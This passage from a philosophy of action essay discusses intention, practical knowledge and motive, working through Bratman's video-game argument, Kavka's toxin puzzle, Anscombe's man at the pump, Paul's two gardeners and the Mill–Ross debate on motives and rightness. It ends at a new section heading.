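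Bratman allows that people can intend to do something without believing they will do it. He might intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that he tends to forget such things once he is on his bicycle. He still plans to stop, though he believes neither that he will nor that he won't.

### The player with two targets

Bratman rejected what he calls the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it, because of the demand for consistency. His argument uses a series of video games. In the first, a skilled player tries to guide a missile into a target. The game is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he hits the target in the way he was trying to. He seems to have hit it intentionally.

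Next, he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still seems to have hit target 1 intentionally, because failing at one game doesn't make his success at the other less intentional.

Finally, the two machines are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. He knows that he can't hit both, but there is a reward for hitting either. He tries for each of them because this improves his chances, and he hits target 1. Bratman argues as follows:

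1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is just the same, so he also intends to hit target 2.
4. Since he knows that he can't hit both, it would be irrational to have both intentions.
5. But the player is not irrational.
6. Therefore, the Simple View is false.

A defender of the Simple View might say that all the player does intentionally is hit one of the two targets. This would be plausible if he had fired a single shot at the pair. But he adjusts each hand by watching a different target, and he stops when he sees that he has hit target 1. A defender could also argue that the reward makes it reasonable for him to have inconsistent intentions. Bratman replies that the player only needs to try for each target, which he can do without intending to hit each one. Some philosophers instead conclude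 from such games that it can be rational to intend two things that one knows to be incompatible.

This disagreement may partly reflect two senses of "intention". If an intention is an aim, the player seems to have two, since he would explain the movements of one hand by saying that he is trying to hit target 2. If an intention is a commitment on which he can base other plans, he probably has no such intention for either target, since he wouldn't arrange his afternoon on the assumption that he will hit target 1. Bratman's argument is convincing about commitments. Bratman concludes that someone who acts intentionally must intend something, but need not intend everything she does intentionally. The player may intend only to try for each target.

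### A million dollars for an intention

In these games the player has a reason to do what he is trying to do. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which someone has a reason to form an intention but no reason to carry it out. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin will make her painfully ill for a day but will do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she will be free to change her mind.

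| | She drinks the toxin | She doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| She intends at midnight to drink it | A million dollars and a day's illness | A million dollars and no illness |
| She doesn't intend at midnight to drink it | No money and a day's illness | No money and no illness |

She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will already have the money or not, and either way she will be better off if she doesn't drink. She can work this out before midnight, so she will expect not to drink the toxin, and it is hard to see how she could intend to do something she expects not to do.

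If she plans to form the intention and drop it in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin. Kavka says that at most she intends to intend to drink it. The billionaire's rules exclude contracts that would give her a reason to drink, such as one that would give all her money to her least favourite political party if she didn't. They also exclude hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

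Kavka thinks the toxin puzzle shows that intentions are not commands to oneself. If they were, the person offered the money would only need to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. He holds that intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons to act. She has no reason to drink the toxin, and her reason to intend to drink it can't take the place of one. Kavka compares intentions with beliefs, which people can't form at will either. If someone offered her a million dollars to believe that the moon is hollow, she would have a reason to want that belief but no new evidence for it. The case also fits Hieronymi's idea that reasons bear on questions. The money bears on whether it would be good to have the intention, but not on whether to drink the toxin.

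### Whether anyone could win the money

David Gauthier argued that a rational person could win the million dollars by intending to drink the toxin and then drinking it. This person does better than someone who never forms the intention, since the money is worth a day's illness, so Gauthier thought it could be rational to adopt the plan and carry it out. But by the afternoon the woman would do even better to keep the money and pour the toxin away, because drinking it will gain her nothing.

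Bratman's work on when to stick to a plan also seems to count against drinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he once proposed a "no-regret" condition, roughly that we should not abandon an intention if we would regret doing so once the planned action was over. This condition gives a dieter a reason to refuse a second dessert that she will regret tomorrow, but it gives the woman no reason to drink the toxin, because she is unlikely to regret avoiding the illness.

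*Examining boxing and toxin* (Goldstein, 2003) compares the woman's situation to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains a smaller sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The player wants to be the kind of person who takes one box, but then to change unexpectedly and take both when the time comes. Similarly, until she has the money, the woman wants to be someone who will drink the toxin.

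Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, agrees that ordinary people would find it very hard to win, but rejects Kavka's explanation. In his example, an evil genius makes a man named Ted drink any non-fatal toxin nearby, unless the genius knows that Ted will drink it intentionally. Ted has drunk toxins in his sleep and has mistaken them for iced tea. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted knows that he will drink the toxin whatever he intends. He can choose only whether to drink it intentionally, and the million dollars gives him a reason to do so. He decides to mix the toxin into a milk shake and drink it at 12:01 the next day.

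Once Ted has the money, he will have no reason to change his mind, because changing it won't save him from the toxin. Mele also supposes that Ted never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it. If the case is possible, Ted intends to do something he knows he has no reason to do, and then does it intentionally. Mele concludes that not all intentions are based on reasons to act. On his view, ordinary people fail to form the intention because they see no reason to drink the toxin and so are convinced that they won't even try. Ted doesn't have this conviction.

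Ted gets the money for intending to drink the toxin, and he would keep it even if the milk shake spilled, so the money gives him no reason to drink. If someone asked why he was drinking the toxin, he could only say that he had decided to, or that he had no particular reason. Anscombe allowed that someone who gives such an answer may be acting intentionally.

Kavka and Mele agree that reasons for intending can differ from reasons for acting. They disagree about whether a reason for intending can produce an intention without a reason for acting, and Mele's answer seems right if we accept Ted's case. Ordinary people, however, can't form an intention just by wanting to have one. The man at the pump can intend to pump because he wants his wages and gets them by pumping. The woman wants the money just as much, but drinking the toxin is not a way to get it.

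### The standard story and the missing agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of action now deny that intentions are combinations of desires and beliefs, though the older view survives in other parts of philosophy. Many causalists have added intentions to their account of action. In a 1992 paper, David Velleman called the result the standard story of action. In this story, a desire for an end and a belief about how to reach it cause an intention, which then causes the agent's body to move.

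Velleman objected that this account leaves out the agent. It describes states that cause other states and then a movement, while the person seems to be only the place where this happens. The objection applies even when every step happens in the usual way, so it differs from the problem of deviant causal chains.

In Velleman's example, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. He later realizes that his grievances had built up over the previous weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies sharper. His desires led to an intention, which led to his words. Yet he may feel that the resentment ended the friendship and that he himself took no part in it.

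Causalists can answer that their story includes the agent by explaining what her acting consists in. Similarly, a physiologist can explain how a man digests his lunch by describing what his stomach and intestines do, and no one complains that this leaves the man out. Velleman agrees that an agent's causing something consists in some of her states causing it, but he thinks the standard story leaves out the most important state.

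Velleman proposes that the missing state is a motive to act in accordance with reasons. A person can stand back from a grudge and ask whether to act on it. But if he asks because he wants to act on good reasons, he can't stand back from that wish in the same way. In later essays in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2014) argues more generally that acting for a reason depends on a constitutive aim, which every action has simply because it is an action. If he is right, we can't separate any full-blooded action from at least one motive, though we could still separate it from more particular motives, such as the grudge.

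Bratman instead holds that people govern themselves when the attitudes that guide them also make up "where they stand", and he gives their plans and policies an important role in this. The man's hidden resolution doesn't seem to be part of where he stood, since he had come to repair the friendship.

Both answers add more states of mind to the explanation. *Agency and Alienation* argues that this is the wrong approach, and that we should consider the agent's place in the world she inhabits instead of looking for her among the workings of the mind. Derk Pereboom is cautiously sympathetic to the general objection that the agent disappears, but thinks it is significantly weaker than a narrower version aimed at one theory of free will.

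The man in the quarrel did end the friendship, and his friend could reasonably blame him for it, so the agent does not seem to have been missing altogether. At most, he was less fully involved than someone who decides to end a friendship and then does so. A causalist can therefore keep the standard story as an account of action in general and add something for actions that are more fully the agent's own.

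### Whether plans need rules of their own

Sergio Tenenbaum has questioned whether future-directed intentions add anything to our understanding of practical rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts from the fact that intentional actions always take time. Suppose a man has melted the butter for an omelette and finds that he has no eggs. He has to get some or give up on the omelette. A man who only plans to make an omelette tomorrow is in much the same position. Both have to take the means to their end, so we don't need a special rule for plans.

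Tenenbaum concludes that any supposed requirement on future-directed intentions is either redundant, because it already applies to actions in progress, or spurious. The holiday case may show the difference. If the woman keeps switching between Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie until every hotel is full, she has failed to take the means to having a holiday. If she switches once and loses nothing by it, it isn't obvious that she has done anything irrational. Bratman thinks she has a reason not to switch even then, because governing her own life over time requires a coherent standpoint. Nefsky and Tenenbaum are sceptical of some requirements of this kind.

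Tenenbaum's argument seems more successful against special rules for intentions than against intentions themselves. Even if the woman follows the same rules as someone already on holiday, we still need to explain why she is booking a hotel in Daytona Beach when her desires favour both places equally, and Bratman can say that her intention explains it.

Other philosophers deny a sharp break between intending to do something and doing it. *Disjunctivism about Intending* proposes that someone who acts with the intention of doing something is either doing it intentionally or failing at it in some way, and that the two cases share no state of intention. It rejects the idea that intending is a plan-like state. This account may fit a man who has nailed two boards together and then run out of wood. It is harder to apply to a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never picks up a hammer, because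 he doesn't seem to have started anything he could fail at.

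## Accounts that place the motive within the action

Causalists disagree about which mental states cause an action, but they agree that some do and that these states are distinct from the action. Anscombe and the philosophers who follow her deny this. On their view, the purpose of the man at the pump belongs to his pumping somewhat as the order of the notes belongs to a tune. The order makes the notes that tune, but it is not an extra note or an event before the music starts. Hegel and Nietzsche reached a similar conclusion by treating actions as expressions of the people who perform them.

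### The cause of what it understands

Anscombe borrowed her account of practical knowledge from Thomas Aquinas. She wrote that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge is "derived from the objects known". Someone who watches a house going up learns how many rooms it has by looking. The builder doesn't need to look, because the house will have the rooms he gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that the craft of building is the cause of the house, and to medieval philosophers who wanted to understand how God knows his creation.

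In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine, but both the list and the record say butter. The detective should correct the mistake in his record. Nobody would correct the shopping list, because the man's mistake is in what he did.

"Cause" here means what Aristotelians call a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is. They contrast it with an efficient cause, an event that sets something going. A sculptor's hammering is an efficient cause of a statue, and the statue's shape is its formal cause. As Paul (2011) points out in *Deviant Formal Causation*, Anscombe never explicitly described her own view in these terms, but many of her readers do.

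The man at the pump shows how such a form might work. In one morning he moves the handle, oils it, moves it again, and walks over to check the cistern. These movements don't look alike, and on other days he may make the same ones for other purposes. On Anscombe's view, they make up a single poisoning because he understands each as a means to it. Without that understanding, he might still make the same movements, but he would not be poisoning anyone intentionally.

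Singh applies the account to a man who waves his hand to get a woman's attention. A causalist thinks he waves for that purpose because a desire to get her attention, together with a belief about waving, causes his hand to move. For Anscombe, he waves for that purpose because he understands himself, in waving, as getting her attention. Anscombe accepted that he had something in mind, but denied that it was a separate experience that someone could identify first and then connect with the waving.

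Anscombe thought this was where Davidson went wrong about deviant causal chains. In her view, any causal connection found between a desire and a movement would be a wrong one, because we could still ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. This argument seems too quick, because being able to ask a question doesn't show that its answer is open. Before anyone knew much chemistry, people could have asked whether a sample of H₂O was really water, and the answer would still have been yes.

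Anscombe may not have meant to offer a theory of action. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, argues that she was describing how we use statements that express an intention, call an action intentional, or give the intention with which someone acted. Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, argues that all three kinds of statement belong to one practice of asking for and giving reasons. Most philosophers who have revived her ideas nevertheless defend them as a rival to causalism.

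### Explaining an action by a larger action

If someone asks a cook why she is breaking eggs, she can answer that she wants to make an omelette or that she is making one. In *Life and Action* (2008), Michael Thompson calls an explanation that mentions a want "sophisticated" and one that mentions only another action "naive". The blog post *Life and Action, again* (2009) quotes him describing sophisticated explanations as moving "from inner to outer, from mind to world".

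Thompson thinks that naive explanations are more basic. Breaking the eggs is part of making the omelette, and the whole explains the part. The man moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is poisoning the household. Neither explanation refers to a state of mind that came before the movement. As Paul explains, a follower of Anscombe says that "she wants to" only specifies a more distant goal that the agent is preparing for but hasn't started on. A cook who is still looking for a recipe says that she wants to make an omelette, but once the eggs are in the pan she says that she is making one.

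These explanations work only while the action is unfinished. "I am moving the handle because I am poisoning them" gives the man's reason, but "I have moved the handle because I have poisoned them" sounds as if he had finished poisoning them before he moved it. Davidson's favourite examples are actions that end almost as soon as they start, such as flipping a switch, so he had little occasion to consider actions in progress.

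An action can be in progress even if it is never completed, as when a woman is crossing the street and a car hits her halfway. An action can also be in progress while the agent does something else. A woman can be writing a letter while she is in the kitchen making a snack. Nothing her body is doing there helps to write the letter, but she is still writing one because she will go back to it and regards what she has written as the beginning of a letter. Her thought of the letter seems to connect the two spells of writing, and this fits Anscombe's idea of a form better than the idea of a push that started her hand moving.

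Thompson and others conclude that intending, preparing and doing are phases of one process. To make an omelette, a cook decides to make one, checks what she has, buys milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs. It makes little difference to her whether we say the "doing" starts at the shop or at the stove. She can explain each phase, including going to the shop, by saying that she is making an omelette. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thompson denies that intending is a mental state. He thinks that to intend something is already to be in progress towards it, though the progress may be so slight that it would be odd to say the person is doing it. A review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Richard Moran and Martin Stone read Anscombe similarly. They think she regarded the different uses of "intention" as "inflections of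 a single form".

The omelette example favours Thompson's account because the cook starts at once and keeps going. A man who intends to build a squirrel house next spring may have done nothing towards it yet. Thompson can say that the man has made very slight progress, but "progress" then seems to mean only that he intends to build it, which leaves intending unexplained.

Zheng argues in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action* that two parts of a complex action can explain each other, so not every naive explanation relates a part to a whole. For example, someone might be warming the plates because she is grilling the fish. Warming plates is not part of grilling fish, but both are parts of making dinner.

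### Against dividing actions into movements and mental causes

Thompson also argues that there is no smallest thing an agent does. Suppose a woman intentionally pushes a stone from a gate to a wall. On the way she pushes it to the halfway point, and she seems to do this intentionally too. She also pushes it halfway to that point, and so on without end. The same argument works for stretches of time, so it applies to nearly every action. Thompson accepts that anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many.

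This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Anscombe's account of practical knowledge. The woman can't tell whether she has pushed the stone one hair's breadth or two, so she can hardly know, while pushing it, that she is pushing it exactly one. It might be better to say that these tiny stretches are parts of something she does intentionally, without saying that she does each of them intentionally.

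Most philosophers had thought that some actions must be basic, meaning that people do them without doing anything else as a means. Arthur Danto argued that otherwise nobody could begin to act, since there would always be something else to do first. Thompson's followers can reply that the woman doesn't have to complete an infinite list of separate tasks, because she gets through all the parts of the push by pushing.

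Douglas Lavin thinks that causalists need basic actions, because they need a point at which the agent's reasoning about means stops and mere movement takes over. If raising an arm is basic, the agent doesn't do it by doing anything else. But raising an arm takes time, so it consists of a series of events, and on this view the agent does not do any of them. Lavin compares the agent to the factory owner in Marx's account of labour, whose ideas other people carry out. The agent gives the order and then, at best, watches her arm go up. Lavin concludes that she would not know her own action in the way that agents do. He proposes instead that an action is a special kind of material process that is itself an exercise of reason, not merely the effect of one.

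The comparison with the factory owner seems unfair to skilled agents. A baseball pitcher may know how to throw without being able to say how his shoulder turns, and he may be able to turn it quite that way only by throwing. He doesn't order his shoulder to turn and wait to see what it does. As Will Small notes in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, many philosophers regard basic actions as exercises of skill. If they are right, an agent could perform an action without reasoning about its parts and still not be estranged from it.

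Anton Ford's objection to causalism doesn't depend on basic actions. Ford argues that philosophers have misunderstood how the general idea of an action relates to narrower and wider ones. A brown table is a table that is also brown, and we can understand "table" and "brown" separately. Ford calls this accidental generality, and thinks the usual approach to action works only if an action is similarly an event with something added. He thinks action is instead a category of its own, which relates to the wider idea of an event as red relates to colour, without anything added. He also thinks we can't explain action in the full sense by adding something to action in general. Similarly, a doctor explains what a heart is by describing what it does when nothing is wrong with it, rather than by describing hearts in general and then adding a feature that healthy ones have.

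Some kinds of action seem to support Ford. Babakhanian (2024), in *On Essentially Intentional Actions*, defends the view that people can do some kinds of things only intentionally. Marrying someone is a plausible example because, unlike tripping, it never happens by accident. If so, there is no neutral event of marrying to which an intention could be added. A causalist can still say that a wedding consists of movements and sounds that count as a wedding partly because of what caused them, just as a burn counts as a sunburn because of what caused it. O'Brien (2017), in *Actions as basic*, thinks that all attempts to build actions out of intentions, tryings and movements face problems, and suggests treating actions themselves as psychologically basic.

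### The lightning and the flash

In *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), Nietzsche remarks that people separate lightning from its flash, as if the lightning were a thing that then did the flashing. He thinks people make the same mistake in popular morality when they separate strength from what strong people do, and imagine behind the strong man a neutral self that could choose whether to be strong. Nietzsche denies that this self exists, and calls the doer a fiction added to the deed. He thinks people want to believe in it because it lets them blame those they resent. In his example, lambs resent birds of prey, and can blame a bird of prey for not being a lamb if they believe it is free to be one.

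Nietzsche says the doer is no more separate from the deed than lightning is from its flash. Taken literally, this would mean there are no agents, since lightning doesn't act for reasons. Robert Pippin reads Nietzsche as denying only that the doer stands behind the deed as a separate cause. In his reading, the doer is in the deed, and we find out what he wanted by understanding what he did. Brian Leiter reads Nietzsche as explaining what people do by relatively fixed facts about their bodies and minds. This reading rejects the freely choosing self but still holds that actions have causes inside the person.

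The comparison with lightning does not fit motives very well, because a man can want revenge for twenty years and never take it, whereas lightning does not exist for years before it flashes. The flash is also light produced by an electrical discharge, so even lightning involves a cause and an effect.

In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel claims that a person's true being is his deed. Elsewhere he criticizes the bad poet who consoles himself with the thought that his mind is full of high ideals. In a 1983 essay on Hegel's philosophy of action, Charles Taylor contrasts the causal view with one on which purposes inhabit actions and can't exist apart from them. Taylor thinks the second view also changes what it is to know one's own purposes. On the second view, an agent at first has only a dim sense of what she is doing and has to work to understand it better.

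In *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008), Pippin adds that an intention is provisional until the agent acts on it. People may discover what they were really committed to only by seeing what they do, and other people's responses help to settle what they did. Velleman's example of a man who met a friend to settle a disagreement but ended the friendship instead fits this view well. Velleman thinks that a resolution to end the friendship had already formed in the man and made his replies harsher. Pippin could say that the resolution became definite only during the quarrel.

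It would be worrying if other people could decide after the event what someone intended. If the man at the pump doesn't know that the water is poisoned, he doesn't become a poisoner because the whole town thinks he is one. Hegel guards against this in the *Philosophy of Right* by holding that agents have a right to answer only for what they knew they were doing. But this protection depends on what the man knew as he pumped, and the town can be wrong about that, so at least one fact about his mind doesn't depend on how anyone later interprets his deed.

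### Whether agents must know what they are doing

If an agent's knowledge gives her action its form, she can't do anything intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. Anscombe supported this by pointing out that someone who answers "Why?" with "I didn't realize I was doing that" rejects the question. But people usually say this when it never occurred to them that they were doing the thing, so it shows at most that an agent must have some idea of what she is doing, which is less than knowledge.

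Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies seems to be a counterexample to Anscombe's claim that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. The man doubts that he is making ten copies, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. Philosophers long thought that this example refuted Anscombe, but her defenders now answer that he is still in the middle of making the copies, and if only five come out, he can make five more. He can therefore know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will finish, just as a woman can know that she is crossing the street without knowing that she will reach the other side.

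Davidson could change the example so that the man gets only one attempt, perhaps in a copying competition. The man may then not know that he is making ten copies. Anscombe's defenders reply that if all ten come out, his success is too accidental to be intentional. This part of their reply is weaker, because if pressing hard usually works, his success is not an accident, even though he may doubt it too much to know that he is making ten copies.

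John Schwenkler describes a case that avoids both replies. A man is filling one of several cisterns in order to poison a household. He knows that some of the cisterns are broken but not which ones. The one he picked is sound, so he is filling it, and he has full control over what he is doing. If someone asks why he is filling the cistern, he can give his reason, so he seems to be filling it intentionally. Yet he can honestly say only that he thinks he is filling it. If he had picked the next cistern, which is broken, he would have thought the same thing and been wrong.

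Schwenkler's example also undermines another argument for Anscombe's claim. The argument is that anyone who is doing something intentionally can correctly assert that she is doing it, and that people can correctly assert only what they know. But the man at the cistern can't correctly assert that he is filling it.

Juan Piñeros Glasscock gives a more general argument, which we can illustrate with a cook who falls asleep as he stirs a sauce:

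1. Someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it.
2. The cook's stirring weakens so gradually that he can't tell the last moment at which he is still stirring intentionally from the moment after it.
3. If he is confident at the last moment that he is stirring, he could easily have been just as confident a moment later and been wrong.
4. If he isn't confident, he doesn't know that he is stirring.
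5. Either way, at the last moment he is stirring intentionally without knowing it.

A defender of Anscombe might say that the cook stops stirring intentionally exactly when he stops thinking he is stirring, so that his thought and his action fade together. This might work if only his attention were failing. But his arm might also weaken until the spoon no longer moves the sauce, and he could miss that moment while wide awake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these arguments put pressure on Anscombe's defenders to give up the first step for practical knowledge. They would then have to explain why something so fragile still counts as knowledge.

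Many philosophers prefer a weaker claim. Davidson thought that an agent must know what she is doing under at least one description, and the man at the cistern knows that he is pumping. Others require only belief, or say only that agents normally know what they are doing. Paul accepts that agents usually know this without observing themselves, but thinks they infer it from their intentions. If she is right, practical knowledge depends on an intention the agent already has, so it can't be what makes the movements an action.

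None of these examples refutes the idea that an agent's understanding of means and ends gives her action its form. The man at the cistern understands how pumping could fill the cistern and how filling it could poison the household. But his understanding can be the same whether the cistern is sound or broken, and a causalist will say that this understanding is an intention, distinct from the filling of the cistern.

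### The two gardeners

According to Paul, Anscombe's followers avoid the problem of deviant causal chains. When Mele's philosopher knocks over the glass because his intention has upset him, they can say that his hand's movement lacks the form of an action, since he doesn't know it as part of distracting the commentator. But Paul argues that they face another kind of deviance, because practical knowledge can also include too much.

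Paul turns Anscombe's two versions of the man at the pump into two gardeners. Murderous Gardener pumps to poison the household, while Indifferent Gardener pumps to earn his pay. Both move in the same way and know, without observing themselves, that they are poisoning the household by filling the cistern. If this knowledge determined what they were doing intentionally, both would be poisoning the household intentionally. But for Indifferent Gardener the poisoning is only a side effect. Paul calls this deviant formal causation because Indifferent Gardener's knowledge seems to give his action the wrong form.

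One reply is that the gardeners would answer "Why?" differently. Paul objects that many people disown things they fully intended, so something has to make the answers true. Another reply is that the gardeners reasoned differently, since the poison played no part in Indifferent Gardener's reasoning. But he knew about the poison when he decided to pump. He could even answer "Why are you poisoning them?" by saying he has to fill the cistern to get paid and there is no other water. Henry Sidgwick would have said that both gardeners intend the poisoning because both foresee it. Anscombe thought that view obviously wrong, and Paul also wants to keep the distinction between aims and side effects.

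An agent's desires also fail to distinguish correctly between what he intends and what is a side effect. To be paid, Indifferent Gardener only needs his employers to believe he is working, so on this test even filling the cistern would be a side effect. A reluctant sadist, on the other hand, might enjoy the thought of the deaths but do nothing extra to bring them about.

Paul's own solution is that an intention is a commitment, not a kind of knowledge, and that it causes the agent to keep pursuing what he is committed to. Suppose the household switches to bottled water. Murderous Gardener will look for another way to poison them, and Indifferent Gardener won't. The two gardeners know the same things about their pumping but have different commitments.

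A follower of Anscombe could reply that the gardeners don't know exactly the same things. One knows that he is pumping in order to poison the household, and the other knows that this isn't his aim. Paul thinks this reply assumes the idea of an aim, which is what we wanted to explain. But many of Anscombe's followers don't try to explain "in order to" in other terms, because they think it is basic. Paul's objection is therefore strongest against those who hope to explain aims by knowledge alone. The others escape it, but they have to admit that the two men's actions differ because of their aims, not because of their knowledge of what is happening.

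Both gardeners intentionally move their arms, pump, and fill the cistern. Even if purposes are part of actions, we can say that the two men did the same thing up to that point, and that only one went on to poison people intentionally.

### Failed attempts and hidden motives

Failed actions are awkward for any view that treats the thought and the deed as one. Interrupted actions cause little trouble, since a woman hit by a car before she reaches the other side was still crossing the street. Anscombe's account also handles her example of a shopper who buys the wrong thing, because his shopping list sets the standard that his purchase fails to meet. Melamed notes that someone who writes without looking can even say that she is writing but perhaps isn't. The first half expresses her intention, and the second allows that she might look and see that she isn't writing.

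People who do nothing at all are a harder case for these accounts. Wittgenstein's laboratory subject says that he is moving his arm while it lies still. He seems to have the same purpose as a man who really is moving his arm, but there is no movement for this purpose to organize. If both men have the same thought, it can exist without the action, as causalists have always said. Anscombe's followers can deny that the two men share a state of mind and hold that one is acting while the other only seems to himself to be acting. They then need to explain why both would say the same thing about what they are doing, and why both would be equally surprised to learn that the arm hadn't moved.

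The two traditions disagree about motives that people hide from themselves. On Singh's reading, Anscombe thinks people can't act for a reason they don't know about. If someone can only say "I don't know why I did it", Anscombe calls the action voluntary but not intentional. She denies that there was a reason the person failed to notice, even if psychoanalysis later persuades them to accept one. An unknown state of mind might have caused the action, but it wouldn't have been the person's reason for it.

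This is hard to accept in the case of the woman who poisons Charles and sincerely believes that she does it from mercy. If what moved her was a wish to have him out of the way, it seems wrong to say that mercy was her reason simply because she understood the poisoning as merciful. Taylor and Pippin can say that she misunderstood her own deed, and that its details might reveal this, for example if she never asked Charles whether he was in pain. But if two states of mind could have led her to do exactly the same thing in the same way, the deed alone won't settle which of them it expressed.

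Even the purposes people know about may not all be within the action. Singh notes that each end in Anscombe's series gives the reason for the step before it, so the reason for the last step, the poisoning, must come from outside the series, and might be revenge or love of justice. Anscombe held that to say "He did this in that he loved the truth" is to interpret the action, not to name its cause. But love of truth also shows in many other things a person does, so it can't exist only in this action.

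### Whether these accounts meet Davidson's challenge

Anscombe's answer to Davidson's challenge is that Larry went to the barber for a haircut, and not for cream soda, if he understood his walk as a way of getting a haircut. This answer works in ordinary cases, but it fails if people can be sincerely wrong about why they acted, which Anscombe thought never happens.

Thompson's answer relies less on what Larry would say. Larry is walking because he is getting a haircut. He wants cream soda, but he isn't buying any, so there is no larger action of buying soda for his walk to be part of. This seems right for that case. But suppose that Larry set out for the haircut and, since he was going anyway, planned to pick up some soda. Both larger actions are now under way, and his walk serves both. We want to say that he went for the haircut, so Thompson has to say that he is walking "because" he is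 getting a haircut and not because he is buying soda, or at least not in the same way. The lecture notes *thompson part three* (2009) ask what this "because" means, since it isn't simply the "because" of efficient causation.

A causalist can say that the desire for a haircut caused Larry to go out. Thompson could say that Larry would have gone out for the haircut alone but not for the soda alone, but Thompson would then have to explain what makes this true. If he treats the "because" as basic, he is no worse off than a causalist who can't say what it is for a desire to cause a movement "in the right way".

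Causalists have an advantage in explaining why people's bodies so regularly do what their purposes require. If an action's purpose is part of what makes it that action, it isn't surprising that the two fit each other, but that doesn't explain why Larry's legs carry him to the barber on the days when he wants a haircut. Paul argues that explaining this requires an efficient cause as well as a formal one. Anscombe's followers can accept that nerves and muscles move Larry's legs, but they would still have to explain how his wanting a haircut is connected to the nerves.

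## Judging an action apart from its motive

Paul's two gardeners both fill the cistern with poisoned water, one to kill the household and the other to earn his pay. Most people would think worse of the man who wants the household dead. It is harder to say whether his action is also worse, or whether his motive matters only to our judgment of his character.

### The tyrant's rescue

Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, held that a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. The Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies objected with a story about a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls the man out, but only so that he can torture him. Davies doubted that calling this rescue morally right would make anything clearer.

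Mill answered in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. He defined intention as what the agent wills to do, and motive as the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant wills to rescue the man and then torture him, so his rescue is the first step of an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. Someone who rescues from duty or kindness does not intend any torture, and so performs a different act. Mill concluded that the morality of an action depends entirely on the intention. The motive does not affect an action's morality if it makes no difference to the act, though it may show whether the agent has a good or bad character.

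Mill's meaning is disputed, and *Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (Dancy, 2000) discusses several interpretations. One difficulty is that a rescuer who hopes for payment rescues as a means to getting paid, just as the tyrant rescues as a means to torture. If the tyrant's further aim makes his act a different one, the hope of payment should do the same, but Mill treated that hope as only a motive.

Mill could say that the tyrant plans to do the torturing himself, while the payment a rescuer hopes for is something another person will do. This distinguishes the later steps of a plan from its hoped-for results. But suppose the tyrant wants his enemy to live on in disgrace, and only has to pull him out of the water to bring that about. By this distinction, his malice would be only a motive, and the rescue would be as right as if a friend had done it.

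A better reply for a utilitarian is that both aims belong to the intention, but only the torture makes the results much worse. The intention then matters mainly because people tend to do what they intend. If the tyrant had a stroke while lifting his enemy out of the water, the enemy would be as safe as if a friend had rescued him.

Mill's line between an act and its motive is easier to draw for the motives Anscombe called backward-looking or interpretative, such as gratitude and friendship, because they need not add anything to what the agent plans to do. When the motive is itself an aim, where we draw the line depends on how much of the agent's plan we include in the act.

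### Right acts and good actions

W. D. Ross, in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, discusses a man who repays a debt only to avoid a lawsuit, and another who repays to tempt his creditor to speculate recklessly with the money. Ross thought that both men did what they ought, though it is natural to say that neither did, because what each owed was the repayment. In his view, their motives affect only the moral worth of what they did. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he had proposed using "act" for the thing done and "action" for doing it from a certain motive, so that someone can do a right act and thereby perform a morally bad action.

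Like the tyrant, the man who hopes to ruin his creditor has a further aim. By Mill's test he seems to perform a different and worse act than an honest debtor, but for Ross he does the right act from a bad motive. Both philosophers hold that motives don't affect whether an act is right, but they disagree about what counts as a motive.

Ross's contemporary H. W. B. Joseph thought that nobody could separate an act from its motive. He argued that without the motive, only the movement of a body remains, which is neither right nor wrong. He imagined one man who eats a plateful of oysters because he likes them, another who hates them but eats them to spare his host's feelings, and a third who eats them to stop a neighbour he dislikes from having two portions. Joseph held that these were three different acts, not three instances of the act of eating oysters.

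Ross replied that Joseph had considered the motive and the movement but left out the agent's setting himself to bring about some change. All three men set themselves to eat a plate of oysters. Ross agreed that every intentional act has a motive, but held that we can still consider the act by itself. Similarly, a body can't have a size without a shape, but we can make true statements about its size without mentioning its shape.

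The comparison shows that we can sometimes judge two things separately even though they can't exist separately. But some properties of a body depend on both its size and its shape, such as whether a box will fit through a door. Rightness might similarly depend on both the act and the motive, so Ross needed further arguments to show that it doesn't.

### Whether anyone can have a duty to act from a motive

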